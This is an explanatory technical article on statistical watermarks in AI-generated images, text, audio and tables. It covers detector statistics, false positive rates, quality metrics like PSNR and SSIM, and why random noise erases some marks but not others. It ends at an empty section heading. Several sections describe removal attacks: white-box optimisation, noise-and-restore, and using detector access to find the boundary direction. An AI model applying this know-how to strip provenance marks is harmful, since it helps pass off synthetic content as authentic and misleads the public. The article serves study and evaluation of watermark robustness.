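# How well content watermarks survive added noise, and what removing them costs in quality

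## What is a statistical watermark, and how does a detector decide that one is present?

A statistical watermark is a hidden pattern in an image, a text, a recording or a table of data that a program can find but a person normally cannot. It is meant to show where the content came from. Generative AI companies now watermark their output on a large scale. Google alone had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by 2025 (Gowal, Bunel et al., *SynthID-Image*, 2025). European Union law requires providers to make synthetic content recognisable to machines.

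The detector is the program that looks for the watermark's pattern. The watermark shifts thousands of pixels, or hundreds of words, slightly in directions determined by a secret key. The detector adds up these shifts and tests whether the total is larger than chance would produce in unmarked content. Many recent systems use a trained neural network instead of an explicit key. Some watermarks also carry a payload, which is a string of bits such as a code for the model or the provider.

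Random noise, meaning changes made by chance and without knowledge of the watermark, makes this evidence harder to detect and also damages the content. Any claim about how well a watermark survives noise therefore requires measurements of both detection and quality.

### Watermarks and metadata labels

A label can also be stored alongside the content instead of inside it. The best-known labelling standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, whose Content Credential, or manifest, is a cryptographically signed record of a file's history. The signature makes the record hard to forge but doesn't keep it attached to the picture. Re-encoding, resizing, taking a screenshot or uploading to a platform strips or invalidates the manifest (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, 2026). A watermark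 has no separate record to lose, because its information is in the pixels or words themselves. NIST, the US standards agency, treats this as the defining feature of a watermark.

Watermarks and manifests can work together. C2PA gives the example of a photojournalist who adds an invisible watermark to a picture before publication. A social media platform strips the manifest, but a reader's browser finds the watermark and uses it to locate a stored copy of the manifest. A content fingerprint can do the same job. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials*, software inserts a watermark into the content but computes a fingerprint without changing the content.

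### Where the pattern lives

A post-hoc watermark is added to content after it is finished. In Google's SynthID-Image, one neural network adds the pattern to a completed image and another reads it. This method works with any image generator, but it always alters the image slightly.

An in-generation watermark is added while the content is being created. One example is Tree-Ring, one of the three schemes tested in the benchmark *WAVES* (2024). It works with diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a picture. Tree-Ring puts its pattern in the starting noise, and its detector runs the generator backwards to estimate that noise and check it for the pattern. Because no unmarked version of the picture exists, nobody can measure how much the watermark changed it. Some in-generation schemes provably do not reduce quality, though Gowal and colleagues warn that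 they can reduce the variety of what a model produces. Each scheme also depends on a particular generator.

In images, a post-hoc pattern consists of small changes to pixel values or to frequency coefficients, the numbers that describe how quickly brightness varies across the image. An in-generation pattern can also affect shapes and layout, because it is present before the image forms.

In text, the watermark is a pattern in the choice of words. Where several words would fit, a language model can favour those selected by a keyed rule. NIST considers text significantly harder to watermark than pictures or sound, because text has less room for a pattern and small changes matter more.

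In audio, the pattern is a faint added signal or a slight change to the balance of frequencies. Its placement can vary even between versions of the same watermark. In AudioSeal, an openly available audio watermark, Kazempourradi and colleagues found most of the energy below about 2 kHz in one version and between about 4 and 6 kHz in another.

To watermark a table, the embedding program changes its values slightly so that more of them fall into ranges set by a key than would by chance. These changes have to leave averages and correlations almost intact, because people use tables for calculations.

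### Two hypotheses, two kinds of error

A detector statistically tests the null hypothesis, H0, that the content carries no watermark against the alternative, H1, that it does. It reduces the content to a single score and declares a watermark if the score reaches a threshold.

A detector can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an unmarked item that it flags as marked, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unmarked items that it flags. A false negative is a marked item that it misses. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of marked items that it flags, so the TPR and the false negative rate add up to 100%.

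Unmarked content tends to score lower than marked content, and the detector's threshold lies between the two distributions of scores. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses. Noise lowers the scores of marked content towards those of unmarked content, and once the two distributions coincide, no threshold can separate them.

### A worked example with 32 bits

Suppose that a watermark carries a payload of 32 bits and that the detector knows which payload to expect. It reads 32 bits out of the image and counts how many agree. An unmarked image contains no message, but the reading program returns 32 bits anyway. If each of them agrees with the expected bit with probability one half, like a fair coin, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of at least k matches is

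$$\mathrm{FPR}(k)=\frac{1}{2^{32}}\sum_{i=k}^{32}\binom{32}{i}$$

An unmarked image will match 16 bits of a 32-bit payload on average. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) required at least 23 matching bits to count a watermark as present. Of all possible 32-bit strings, 1.003% match a given payload in 23 or more places, so the false positive rate is about one unmarked image in a hundred.

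That rate is tolerable in an experiment but too high for a large platform. A service that checks a million unmarked images a day would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them. To allow at most one false alarm in a million, the detector must require 30 matches out of 32, for which the formula gives a rate of about 0.12 in a million. Requiring only 29 would give 1.3 in a million, slightly over the limit.

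The stricter rule allows up to two misread bits, while the looser one allows up to nine. The table gives the chance that a marked image passes each rule after damage, assuming that the damage affects each bit independently. The first column is the bit accuracy, the share of payload bits that the detector reads correctly.

| Bit accuracy after damage | Passes with 23 of 32 required | Passes with 30 of 32 required |
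|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 79% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 37% |
| 80% | 91% | 3% |
| 50% (pure guessing) | 1% | 0.00001% |

The same noisy image can therefore count as watermarked under one rule and clean under another. Setting a low false positive rate makes any watermark easier to miss, so a robustness figure is hard to interpret without the false positive rate used to measure it.

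Real damage is spread less evenly across images than assumed in the table. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested a 32-bit image watermark called WAM after ordinary JPEG compression. On average, 99.4% of the bits survived, and 97.6% of the images passed the 30-match rule. If every image had lost bits at the same rate, about 99.9% would have passed, so the errors must have been concentrated in a few images.

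With a longer payload, a smaller share of the bits has to match. For the same limit of one false alarm in a million, the detector needs 30 of 32 bits to match (94%), 74 of 100, 167 of 256 (65%), or 589 of 1,024 (58%). The share falls because chance agreement stays closer to one half as the number of bits grows. However, more bits have to share the same faint signal, so each becomes harder to read. A 16-bit payload can't meet the limit, because even a perfect match happens by chance about 15 times in a million.

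Some detectors count something other than payload bits. The z-score, the number of standard deviations a count lies above its chance average, puts these different counts on a common scale. The image scheme in *Where is the Watermark?* (2025) checks 144 coefficients in each block of a picture, and about half should fall in a favoured set by chance. The average is therefore 72, with a standard deviation of 6. The threshold of 82 is about 1.7 standard deviations above that average, which corresponds to a false positive rate of 5% per block. For comparison, 23 matches out of 32 give a z-score of about 2.5, and 30 out of 32 give about 4.9.

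### When the coins are not fair

These calculations depend on the fair-coin assumption. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested it by comparing the bits that decoders read from unmarked images with payloads those images had never carried. For WAM, the best of 17,000 comparisons matched 26 of 32 bits, well below 30 and about what coin tosses would produce. Gowal and colleagues, however, cite earlier evidence that individual bits usually do not behave like fair coins, and they set their thresholds from the scores of held-out unmarked images instead of from a formula.

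Measuring a small false positive rate directly takes many unmarked items. Kazempourradi and colleagues found no false positives in 85 unmarked images, but that result alone is compatible with a true rate as high as 4.2%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 3,688 independent unmarked items with no false positives.

A detector's reliability depends on its decision rule as well as its neural network. TrustMark, an image watermark from Adobe, has an error-correcting decoder that repairs damaged payloads and reports a watermark whenever the repair succeeds. Random bits are sometimes close enough to a valid payload for the repair to succeed, and in the same benchmark the TrustMark variants flagged between 5.9% and 15.3% of unmarked images. When the researchers instead compared the same readings with the one expected payload and required 74 of 100 bits to match, the false alarms disappeared.

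Detection is harder when the detector does not know which message to expect. *PIVOT* (2026) treats this as a choice among many hypotheses, one for "unmarked" and one for each possible message, and a single wrong bit makes the whole message wrong. The in-generation watermark *CLaW* (2026) compares the recovered bits with a register of user codes. Each additional code increases the chance of a false match. With 1,000 codes and a false positive limit of one in a million per code, the overall false positive rate can reach one in a thousand. Recovering the exact message also fails long before detection does. At one low-strength setting of the 256-bit watermark PixelSeal, Kazempourradi and colleagues found that every image passed the matching test after JPEG compression, but all 256 bits were recovered correctly from only 31.8% of images.

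### Detection rates at a fixed false alarm rate

Any detector can find more watermarks by accepting more false alarms, so a fair comparison fixes the false positive rate (FPR) and reports the true positive rate (TPR). *WAVES* uses TPR at 0.1% FPR, which is the share of marked images that score above a threshold exceeded by only one unmarked image in a thousand. *WAVES* rejects a popular alternative, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR, because a detector can score well on it and still perform badly at the low false alarm rates that matter in practice.

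Gowal and colleagues add that the threshold has to stay the same for every kind of damage. A deployed detector has no record of whether someone added noise to an image, compressed it or cropped it, so researchers who adjust the threshold for each case get overly optimistic results.

### What counts as removed, and what counts as still useful

A watermark counts as removed when the marked item's detection score falls below a threshold, though traces of the pattern may remain. The threshold is set in advance to give a stated false positive rate. Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, set that rate at one in a million and count an attack on an image as successful if the image's score falls below the threshold. Zhao and colleagues also define a stricter kind of removal, in which no detector, even one not yet invented, could reliably distinguish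 the treated image from a treated image that never had a watermark.

Destroying the content removes its watermark, so a successful removal must also preserve the content's utility, meaning that the content still serves its purpose. Utility depends mostly on how a photograph looks, what a text means, how a recording sounds, and what an analyst can learn from a table.

The most common measure for images is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. It takes the difference between two images at every pixel, squares it and averages the results to give the mean squared error (MSE). For pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white),

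$$\mathrm{PSNR}=-10\,\log_{10}(\mathrm{MSE})$$

The unit is the decibel. Higher values mean greater similarity, and each drop of 20 dB means pixel errors ten times as large. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a mean squared error of 0.0001, which gives 40 dB. A standard deviation of 0.05 gives about 26 dB, and 0.1 gives 20 dB. Measured values are slightly higher because pixels cannot go beyond black or white. In an ordinary image with 256 grey levels, noise of these three strengths typically changes a pixel by about 2.5, 13 and 25 levels. Most people would miss the weakest noise, notice grain in a clear sky at 26 dB and find the picture plainly degraded at 20 dB.

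Watermarks are much fainter than the stronger noise. In the study by Kazempourradi and colleagues, the image settings that met the benchmark's robustness requirements had PSNRs of about 39 to 51 dB, or typical changes of one to three grey levels. PSNR values from different studies are not always directly comparable, because Gesny and Giboulot compare the attacked image with the watermarked one, while Zhao and colleagues compare it with the unmarked original.

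PSNR treats all errors alike, wherever they fall. The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes somewhat closer to human vision by comparing small windows of the two images:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

Here μ is a window's average brightness and σ² is its variance, which reflects contrast. The covariance σ<sub>xy</sub> measures whether light and dark areas coincide, and the small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and the whole image's index is the average over all windows. Grain in a smooth sky lowers SSIM more than the same grain in foliage, where the texture hides it.

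Neither number replaces human judgement. Gowal and colleagues collected 10,000 ratings for each of several watermarks, showing people either the marked or the unmarked version of a generated image and asking them to look for visual flaws. They measured visibility by the difference in how often raters reported flaws in the two versions. This measure had little correlation with the computed metrics. For example, TrustMark-Q and an early version of Video Seal did well on the metrics but poorly with the raters, partly because small but obvious flaws hardly affect an average over the whole picture.

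When people process content rather than look at it, performance on a later task is more informative. An analyst might train one predictive model on the altered table and another on the original, then compare their accuracy on unaltered real records. The analyst could also run transcription software on a speech recording before and after the change.

### Reading a quality-against-detection curve

Detection and quality should be plotted together. *WAVES* applies each attack at a range of strengths and plots the remaining true positive rate, at a 0.1% false positive rate, against the loss of quality. With quality loss on the horizontal axis, the curve usually begins at the top left, where the image is intact and the detector finds nearly every watermark, and falls as the attack grows stronger.

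A curve that drops steeply near the left edge means that the watermark can be removed with almost no loss of quality, while one that stays high until far to the right means that the image becomes useless before the watermark is gone. Readers can use the graph to find how many watermarks remain at a given loss of quality, or how much quality is lost by the time detection falls below, say, 10%. A stricter false positive rate lowers the whole curve.

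Gesny and Giboulot instead plot the share of successful removals against PSNR. Their attacker had full knowledge of the detector and computed the smallest change that would remove the watermark. For two recent neural watermarks, Video Seal and TrustMark, removal succeeded at about 60 dB, a change of roughly a quarter of one grey level. Removing Broken-Arrows, a scheme built on classical signal processing, took errors ten times as large, at about 40 dB. The attacker calculated these changes to lower the detector's score, so the results don't directly show how the watermarks would survive random noise of the same size.

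### What the attacker knows

How much an attacker can achieve depends heavily on what they know about the detector. Gesny and Giboulot distinguish four levels. A white-box attacker knows fully how the detector works. A black-box attacker can only submit images to it and receive a yes or no. An oracle attacker has no detector but uses a substitute as a guide, such as a program that rates image quality. A blind attacker has none of these.

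Unless an experiment states otherwise, robustness to noise here means robustness against a blind attacker, who has the marked content but no key, no access to the detector and no original copy. Zhao and colleagues make the same assumption, but allow the attacker any amount of computing power and outside software. Their attacker can therefore add random noise alone, or use a noise-and-restore attack, in which a denoiser or a generative model rebuilds a clean version of the noisy image. A blind attacker cannot tell when the watermark is gone, so they have to choose the amount of noise in advance, and any excess damages the content for no benefit.

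## Why can a change too small to notice erase one watermark and leave another intact?

Two watermarks that alter a picture by the same amount can differ greatly in how much noise they withstand, because their detectors read the alteration differently. Some detectors read each pixel value separately, so noise only has to disturb single values to erase the watermark. Others add up evidence from the whole picture, so random errors largely cancel out.

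A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels, for example, has three colour values per pixel, or 786,432 in all. A standard image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255.

### A message in the lowest bit

In binary, each of these values takes eight digits. The lowest digit, or least significant bit, shows only whether the value is even or odd, and changing it moves the value by one level, for example from 150 to 151. A program can write a message into the picture by making a value even for each 0 and odd for each 1. About half the values already have the right parity, so the program moves only the other half by one level. The result has a PSNR of about 51 dB, which means the change is far too small for anyone to see.

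In the patent *Secure Spread Spectrum Watermarking for Multimedia Data*, Cox, Kilian and Shamoon (2001) trace the idea to an earlier patent application by L. F. Turner, who proposed replacing the "insignificant" bits of randomly selected audio samples with an identification code.

Now suppose someone adds random noise with a standard deviation of one grey level and rounds the values back to whole numbers. A bit flips whenever the rounded noise is an odd number. The noise rounds to plus or minus one for 48.3% of values and to plus or minus three for 1.2%, so about 49.5% of the bits flip. A program that reads the message now gets 50.5% of the bits right, where guessing would get 50%, so the message is gone. The noisy image has a PSNR of about 48 dB, and nobody would see a difference.

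For noise with a standard deviation σ of about half a level or more, the share of flipped bits is very nearly

$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{2}{\pi}\,e^{-\pi^2\sigma^2/2}$$

The damage sets in abruptly because σ is squared in the exponent. Noise of a quarter of a level flips 4.6% of the bits, and noise of half a level flips 31%. At two levels, the flip rate is within two billionths of one half.

Repeating the message helps only up to a point. *Combining Self-Embedding Audio Watermarking with Ultra-Low-Bitrate Neural Codecs* (2026) still uses the lowest one, two or four bits of each audio sample. The method stores many copies of a compressed version of the recording in those bits and recovers each bit of the message by majority vote. This works well against edits to part of a recording, because the intact copies outvote the damaged ones, but noise across the whole recording damages every copy. Recovering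 a bit correctly 95% of the time takes about 17 copies if the noise flips 31% of the bits, and about 32,000 if it flips 49.5%. The example picture has room for only 24 bits repeated 32,000 times each.

A detector that has all 786,432 expected bits can still find the watermark after the message is lost. After noise with a standard deviation of one level, the number of matching bits is about 8 standard deviations above chance, which is ample evidence of the watermark. Increasing the noise to 1.25 levels reduces that margin to about 0.5 standard deviations, while the picture still has a PSNR of 46 dB.

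### Marks that depend on quantisation steps

Lowest-bit marks are one kind of quantisation watermark. Quantisation means rounding a value to the nearest point on a grid. Chen and Wornell (2001) described the general method in *Quantization Index Modulation*. The embedding program uses two interleaved grids, one for 0 and one for 1, and moves each value to the nearest point on the grid for the bit being stored. The detector reads the bit by finding which grid has the point closest to the value. In the lowest-bit scheme, the two grids are the even and odd numbers.

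The gap d between neighbouring points that stand for different bits determines how much noise the watermark tolerates. The detector reads a value correctly as long as the noise moves it by less than d/2. The flip rates above apply to any gap if σ is measured in units of d, so noise with σ = d always flips about 49.5% of the bits.

Widening the gap makes the mark harder to erase but also more visible. Points on the same grid lie 2d apart, and rounding to such a grid gives a mean squared error of (2d)²/12, or d²/3. Noise with a standard deviation of d has three times that power. So if each value carries its own bit, noise about 5 dB stronger than the watermark's own distortion makes the message unreadable, whatever the step size. A mark of this kind at 40 dB has a gap of about 4.4 grey levels, and noise at about 35 dB erases it, long before the picture looks plainly degraded.

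Moving the message from pixels to frequency coefficients doesn't remove the weakness. Cox and his co-inventors list several schemes that hide the message in coefficients and treat them as equivalent to lowest-bit marking, because a small amount of noise can still change the embedded values.

### A pattern across the whole picture

Spread-spectrum radio spreads a narrow signal over a wide band of frequencies, so that very little of its energy lies at any one frequency. *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia* (Cox, Kilian and colleagues, 1997) applied this idea to watermarks. The watermark is a long list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve (the patent gives 1,000 numbers as an example). The embedding program adds them to the frequency components that matter most to human perception, because compression and filtering tend to discard the others.

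The detector knows the pattern and adds up how well the received picture matches it. Call the original values x, the pattern w and the received values y, and suppose that the detector also has the original. It subtracts x from y, multiplies each difference by the corresponding number in the pattern and adds up the products. Dividing by the noise level σ and by the pattern's length gives a score in standard deviations:

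$$S=\frac{\sum_i (y_i-x_i)\,w_i}{\sigma\,\lVert w\rVert},\qquad \lVert w\rVert=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If the pattern is absent, only noise remains, and the score averages zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the pattern is present, the average rises to the pattern's length divided by the noise level. A pattern with a typical strength a in each of n values has length a√n, so the average score is

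$$\frac{\lVert w\rVert}{\sigma}=\sqrt{n}\,\frac{a}{\sigma}$$

On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a pattern at 40 dB has a typical strength of 0.01 and, over 786,432 values, a length of 8.9. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 is five times as strong as the pattern in each value and lowers the picture to 26 dB, but the detector's score still averages about 177 standard deviations.

The factor √n is the averaging gain. In one value, the pattern shifts the score by only a fifth of a standard deviation, which is useless as evidence. Over many values, the pattern's contributions grow in proportion to n, while the random errors partly cancel and grow only as √n. A hundred values give a score of 2, and ten thousand give 20. Cox and his co-inventors describe the same relationship in terms of design: a designer who quadruples the number of places can halve the strength in each one without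 losing resistance to noise.

A threshold of 4.75 standard deviations allows about one false alarm in a million. The noise would need a standard deviation of 1.87, almost twice the range from black to white, to pull the average score down to that threshold. The formula is only approximate at such extremes, but the picture would be unrecognisable at much lower noise levels.

The patent's detector uses a similarity score that also follows a standard bell curve when the watermark is absent. The inventors consider scores above 5 very unlikely to arise by chance, and the probability under that curve is about one in 3.5 million. In one experiment, they tested a marked image against 100 random watermarks, including the correct one, which produced by far the strongest response.

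### When the detector does not have the original

A platform that checks an uploaded picture rarely has an unmarked copy to subtract. The picture itself then enters the sum and, as Chen and Wornell point out, interferes with the pattern much as noise does. Suppose that the picture's values vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.2, and treat them as independent. The average score becomes

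$$\frac{\lVert w\rVert}{\sqrt{0.2^2+\sigma^2}}$$

With no noise, the score is 44. Noise of 0.05 lowers it to 43, a loss of about 3%, and noise of 0.1, which plainly degrades the picture, lowers it only to 40. Not having the original weakens detection far more than the noise does, because the picture varies much more than the noise.

Su and Girod (2000), in *Fundamental Performance Limits of Power-Spectrum Condition-Compliant Watermarks*, reached a similar conclusion for a harsher treatment that combined filtering with noise. They assumed a watermark with a thousandth of the picture's power. Interference from the picture caused most of the detector's errors over a wide range of distortion. At one level of distortion, a detector needed 10,000 values to reach an error rate of one in a million if it had the original picture, and 100,000 if it didn't.

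The assumption of independence matters less than it might seem, even though neighbouring pixels in a real photograph are alike. Vučković (2010), in *Embedding Strength Criteria for AWGN Watermark, Robust Against Expected Distortion*, shows that if the pattern is random and unrelated to the picture, the interference depends only on the sum of the squares of the picture's values. That sum includes overall brightness, so for a picture with an average value of 0.5, the score would be about 16 instead of 44 unless the detector first subtracted the average. Vučković also shows that interference shrinks as pictures get larger, so a large picture can carry a fainter pattern.

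Quantisation can remove the interference altogether. In Chen and Wornell's spread-transform method, the embedding program rounds one weighted sum over many values instead of rounding each value, which puts all the permitted distortion into a single, very wide gap. For one bit across the whole example picture at 40 dB, the gap is 15.4, while noise of 0.05 per value moves the sum by only about 0.05. The noise in the sum would have to reach 154 times its standard deviation to cause an error. The lowest-bit mark therefore fails because its steps are so small, not because it uses quantisation.

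A fair comparison requires two watermarks that distort the picture equally. Patchwork, a 1995 scheme also described in the patent, picks random pairs of points, then brightens one point in each pair and darkens the other by one level. Its detector adds up the differences between the two points in each pair and doesn't need the original picture. With 196,608 pairs, Patchwork changes half of the picture's values by one level, just as the lowest-bit message does. The table gives average z-scores for both marks, assuming each detector knows the full pattern and the picture varies as before.

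| Noise (grey levels) | PSNR after noise | Lowest-bit mark | Patchwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no change | 887 | 12.3 |
| 0.5 | 53 dB | 329 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 48 dB | 8 | 12.3 |
| 1.25 | 46 dB | 0.5 | 12.3 |
| 12.75 | 26 dB | 0 | 11.9 |

The lowest-bit mark initially provides overwhelming evidence of its presence, because the picture does not interfere with it, but noise too faint to see destroys all of that evidence. Patchwork provides much less evidence to begin with, but the same noise removes very little of it. Patchwork's inventors suspected that it might not survive random changes of a single level, but their own averaging argument suggests that such changes would hardly move the sum. However, this version of Patchwork shows only that a mark is present, while the lowest bits can hold a message of 786,432 bits.

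### Why random noise misses the pattern

We can also see the averaging gain geometrically by treating the picture as a point in a space with 786,432 dimensions, one for each value. The watermark moves the point 8.9 in one particular direction. Noise of 0.05 per value moves it about 44, five times as far, but in a random direction.

In a space with so many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to any direction chosen in advance. A random arrow typically has 71% of its length along a given line in two dimensions, 58% in three, and a fraction 1/√n in n dimensions. For the example picture that is about 0.11%, so noise with a total length of 44 moves the picture by only about 0.05 along the watermark's direction. Almost all of the noise degrades the picture without affecting the detector's sum.

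Anyone who knew the pattern exactly could recover the original picture by subtracting it, with no more distortion than adding it caused. Subtracting part of it would be enough to avoid detection. When the detector lacks the original, removing 89% of the pattern lowers the score from 44 to the threshold of 4.75. Random noise, which isn't aimed at the pattern, would need about 200 times the total length of that change to lower the average score as far.

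Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general version of this result for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into classes. A watermark detector is a classifier with two classes. The surface where a classifier's answer changes is called its decision boundary. To cross it, a change in a random direction has to be roughly √d times as long as the shortest change that crosses it, where d is the number of dimensions. This holds up to a constant factor for a detector that compares a weighted sum with a threshold, because its boundary is flat. It also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. In the researchers' experiments, neural networks for image recognition followed the predicted relationship closely.

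The theorem also covers someone with partial knowledge, who can choose the best change within a random subspace of m dimensions. That change must be about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one. Access to even 1% of the dimensions removes most of the difference in length between random and aimed changes. The required length is then about 10 times the shortest, compared with about 887 times for purely random noise in the example picture.

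The shape of the noise matters less than its direction. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the analysis to other kinds of noise, including noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. The effect depends mainly on how much of the noise's variance lies along the direction that crosses the boundary. When the noise is equally strong in every direction, the factor is again √d.

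The same geometry explains why the lowest-bit mark has no such protection. Its detector decides on each value separately, so each decision has only one dimension and the square-root factor is one. The nearest boundary is half a grey level away in either direction. None of the noise falls in directions that don't affect the decision, so random noise works almost as well as an aimed change.

Gesny and Giboulot's white-box attacker removed Video Seal and TrustMark at 60 dB. For a detector with a flat boundary and an image of 786,432 values, the theorem implies that random noise with the same effect would be at about 1 dB, which would obliterate the picture. A trained network's boundary may not stay flat over such a distance, so only measurements can show how much noise these watermarks survive. The argument also does not cover noise followed by restoration, because the restoring program makes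 a second change that may not be random with respect to the pattern.

### When a small change is enough

Faint noise erases a fine-grained mark because every step is small. A spread-out mark can also be weak if too few values carry it. With the same strengths as before, a pattern of 0.01 against noise of 0.05, a detector that has the original gets a score of only about 6 from 1,000 values and 2 from 100. Cropping a picture, or starting with a small one, therefore reduces the detection margin even when the pattern in the remaining area is intact.

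A long payload has a similar effect. Suppose a program divides the example picture equally among 256 bits, and the detector doesn't have the original. After noise of 0.05, the score for each bit is about 2.7, and the detector misreads roughly 0.4% of the bits. With 1,024 bits and the same total amount of watermark, the score for each bit falls to about 1.3, and the detector misreads about 9%.

The formulas assume that the detector adds up the evidence correctly, but a learned decoder is a neural network, and it can misread noisy input that differs from its training examples even when the pattern is still there. In the audio tests in *LambdaMark* (2026), noise with a hundredth of the recording's power reduced detection of two learned watermarks, AudioSeal and WavMark, almost to chance. WavMark's decoder recovered almost none of the payload bits, although guessing would have recovered half,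 and the researchers concluded that it was reading the bits as their opposites. A consistent reversal is itself a trace of the watermark, so in this case the noise seems to have made the decoder fail without erasing the pattern.

Finally, a small change can erase a watermark if the attacker knows which direction to make it in. Optimised attacks search for such a direction, so they need much less distortion than random noise. *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2025) measured this advantage for watermarks in the starting noise of an image generator. Knowledge of the detector's boundary reduced the distortion needed by a factor of up to 15 compared with random noise. In one of the generators studied, the starting noise has 16,384 dimensions, for which a flat boundary would allow a factor of about 128. Either the boundary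 is not flat or the attack did not find the shortest route across it.

If the direction stays secret, most of the advantage disappears. Lee and colleagues hid the boundary behind a secret transformation and proved, under certain conditions on the watermark, that no efficient attacker who sees only marked images can do better than random noise. Lee and Chang (*Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, 2026) showed that this protection fails when an attacker can submit batches of images to the detector and learn the secret from its outputs. Their replacement scheme uses a new transformation for every image. Even with batched access, no efficient attacker can do appreciably better against it than random noise √2 times as large as the attacker's change, or about 41% larger. They also proved that this factor cannot be reduced for their scheme.

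## How well do image watermarks survive noise alone?

Most recent image watermarks survive random noise that is easy to see. The main exceptions are older schemes and a few newer ones whose detectors miss roughly a tenth to a fifth of marked images under strong noise. In the largest comparisons, noise is one of the milder distortions, and rotating or cropping an image defeats far more detectors.

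### Noise compared with other damage

*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), the widest comparison to date, tested 32 watermarks against 34 kinds of damage. The watermarks dated from 2007 to 2025; 26 were post-hoc and six in-generation. The study started from 1,000 photographs and 1,000 AI-generated pictures and processed more than 2.8 million images. Its main results use a false positive rate of 0.01%, or one unmarked image in 10,000 wrongly flagged as watermarked.

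Mild noise, mild JPEG compression and changes in brightness were among the weaker treatments. Regeneration, in which a generative model rebuilds the picture, was the most destructive. Among ordinary edits, rotation by 30 degrees did the most harm, and cropping also ranked high. Many watermarks that easily survived noise and compression failed completely after the rotation.

The difference is that noise leaves every part of the pattern where the detector checks for it. A rotated picture still contains nearly all of the pattern, but a detector that adds up evidence pixel by pixel compares each pixel with the wrong part of the key, so the contributions cancel almost as they would in an unmarked picture. A few schemes avoid this by first estimating how the picture has moved.

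Abud and colleagues also increased the strength of Gaussian noise, whose values follow a bell curve, and recorded the share of payload bits that each decoder misread. Of the treatments they varied this way, noise raised the error rate most smoothly. Most watermarks lost bits gradually, as expected from the averaging argument for a pattern spread over many pixels. Under a targeted attack called WMForger, by contrast, nearly all the watermarks stayed readable up to a similar, fairly low level of distortion, and then the error rate jumped to that of guessing.

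Two watermarks held up exceptionally well even under very strong noise: WAM, the neural watermark with a 32-bit payload, and DCT CAISS, a spread-spectrum scheme that hides 800 bits in frequency coefficients without a neural network. DCT CAISS dates from 2011, so resistance to strong noise is not new. Using frequency coefficients doesn't guarantee that resistance, since the older DWT-DCT schemes also use them and performed close to chance under most of the treatments.

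Earlier benchmarks were much narrower. *WAVES*, from 2024, tested three watermarks against 20 attacks. Gowal and colleagues criticise it for leaving out several types of noise. Besides Gaussian noise, they list salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, and speckle, which is stronger in brighter areas, as commonly overlooked. *WAVES* remains useful for its method of comparison, but its scores cover few of the watermarks now in use.

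### How the false alarm limit changes the result

The detection rate for HiDDeN, a neural watermark from 2018 with a 30-bit payload, depends heavily on the detector's threshold. Abud and colleagues detected it in an average of 82% of marked images across all treatments at a false positive rate of 10%, but in only 1% at a false positive rate of one in 100 million.

The binomial formula explains most of this fall. The detector must match 20 of the 30 bits to keep false alarms below 10%. It must match all 30 to keep them below one in 100 million, because even 29 matches would occur by chance about three times in 100 million. At that limit, the detector misses the watermark if a single bit is misread. In a separate test on five sets of images, the decoder recovered HiDDeN's complete message less than 1% of the time, which agrees with the 1% detection rate. A 256-bit watermark such as PixelSeal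 needs to match only about 68% of its bits to meet the same limit, and its detection rate fell much less.

These thresholds assume that the bits read from unmarked images behave like fair coins, which Gowal and colleagues doubt. Abud and colleagues checked the assumption with TrustMark by adding increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to 5,000 marked photographs. They then compared detection rates under the formula with rates based on 100,000 unmarked photographs. A statistical test showed that the bits were not perfectly fair and independent, but the two sets of detection rates differed only slightly at false positive rates of 1% and below. The check covers only one watermark and false positive rates down to one in 10,000, because 100,000 photographs are far too few to confirm a rate of one in 100 million.

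### Larger pictures tolerate more noise

Image size also matters. Abud and colleagues repeated their tests of 24 post-hoc watermarks on five sets of images, ranging from 299 by 299 pixels to 2040 by 1300. Between the smallest and largest images, the average share of misread bits fell from 20.8% to 14.7%, and the average detection rate rose from 59% to 72.5%. All but one of the watermarks did better on the largest images than on the smallest.

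Most of these watermarks work at a fixed size, typically between 224 and 512 pixels a side. The embedding program computes the pattern at that size and enlarges it to fit the picture. The detector shrinks the picture before reading the watermark. This averages neighbouring pixels, which removes much of the noise but leaves the watermark readable because its pattern is coarse enough to survive the shrinking.

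When a detector shrinks a picture from 2040 by 1300 pixels to 256 by 256, about 40 original pixels go into each new one. If it averages them, independent noise becomes weaker by a factor of √40, or about 6.4. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which plainly degrades the original picture, then drops to about 0.016. Shrinking a picture of 299 by 299 pixels to the same size barely weakens the noise.

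The share of misread bits varied more with picture size for watermarks with long payloads. Across the five sets, it varied by only 1.9 percentage points for StegaStamp, which makes strong changes to the picture and carries 100 bits, but by 12 points for ChunkySeal, which carries 1,024 bits with much less signal behind each.

### Google's comparison of eight watermarks

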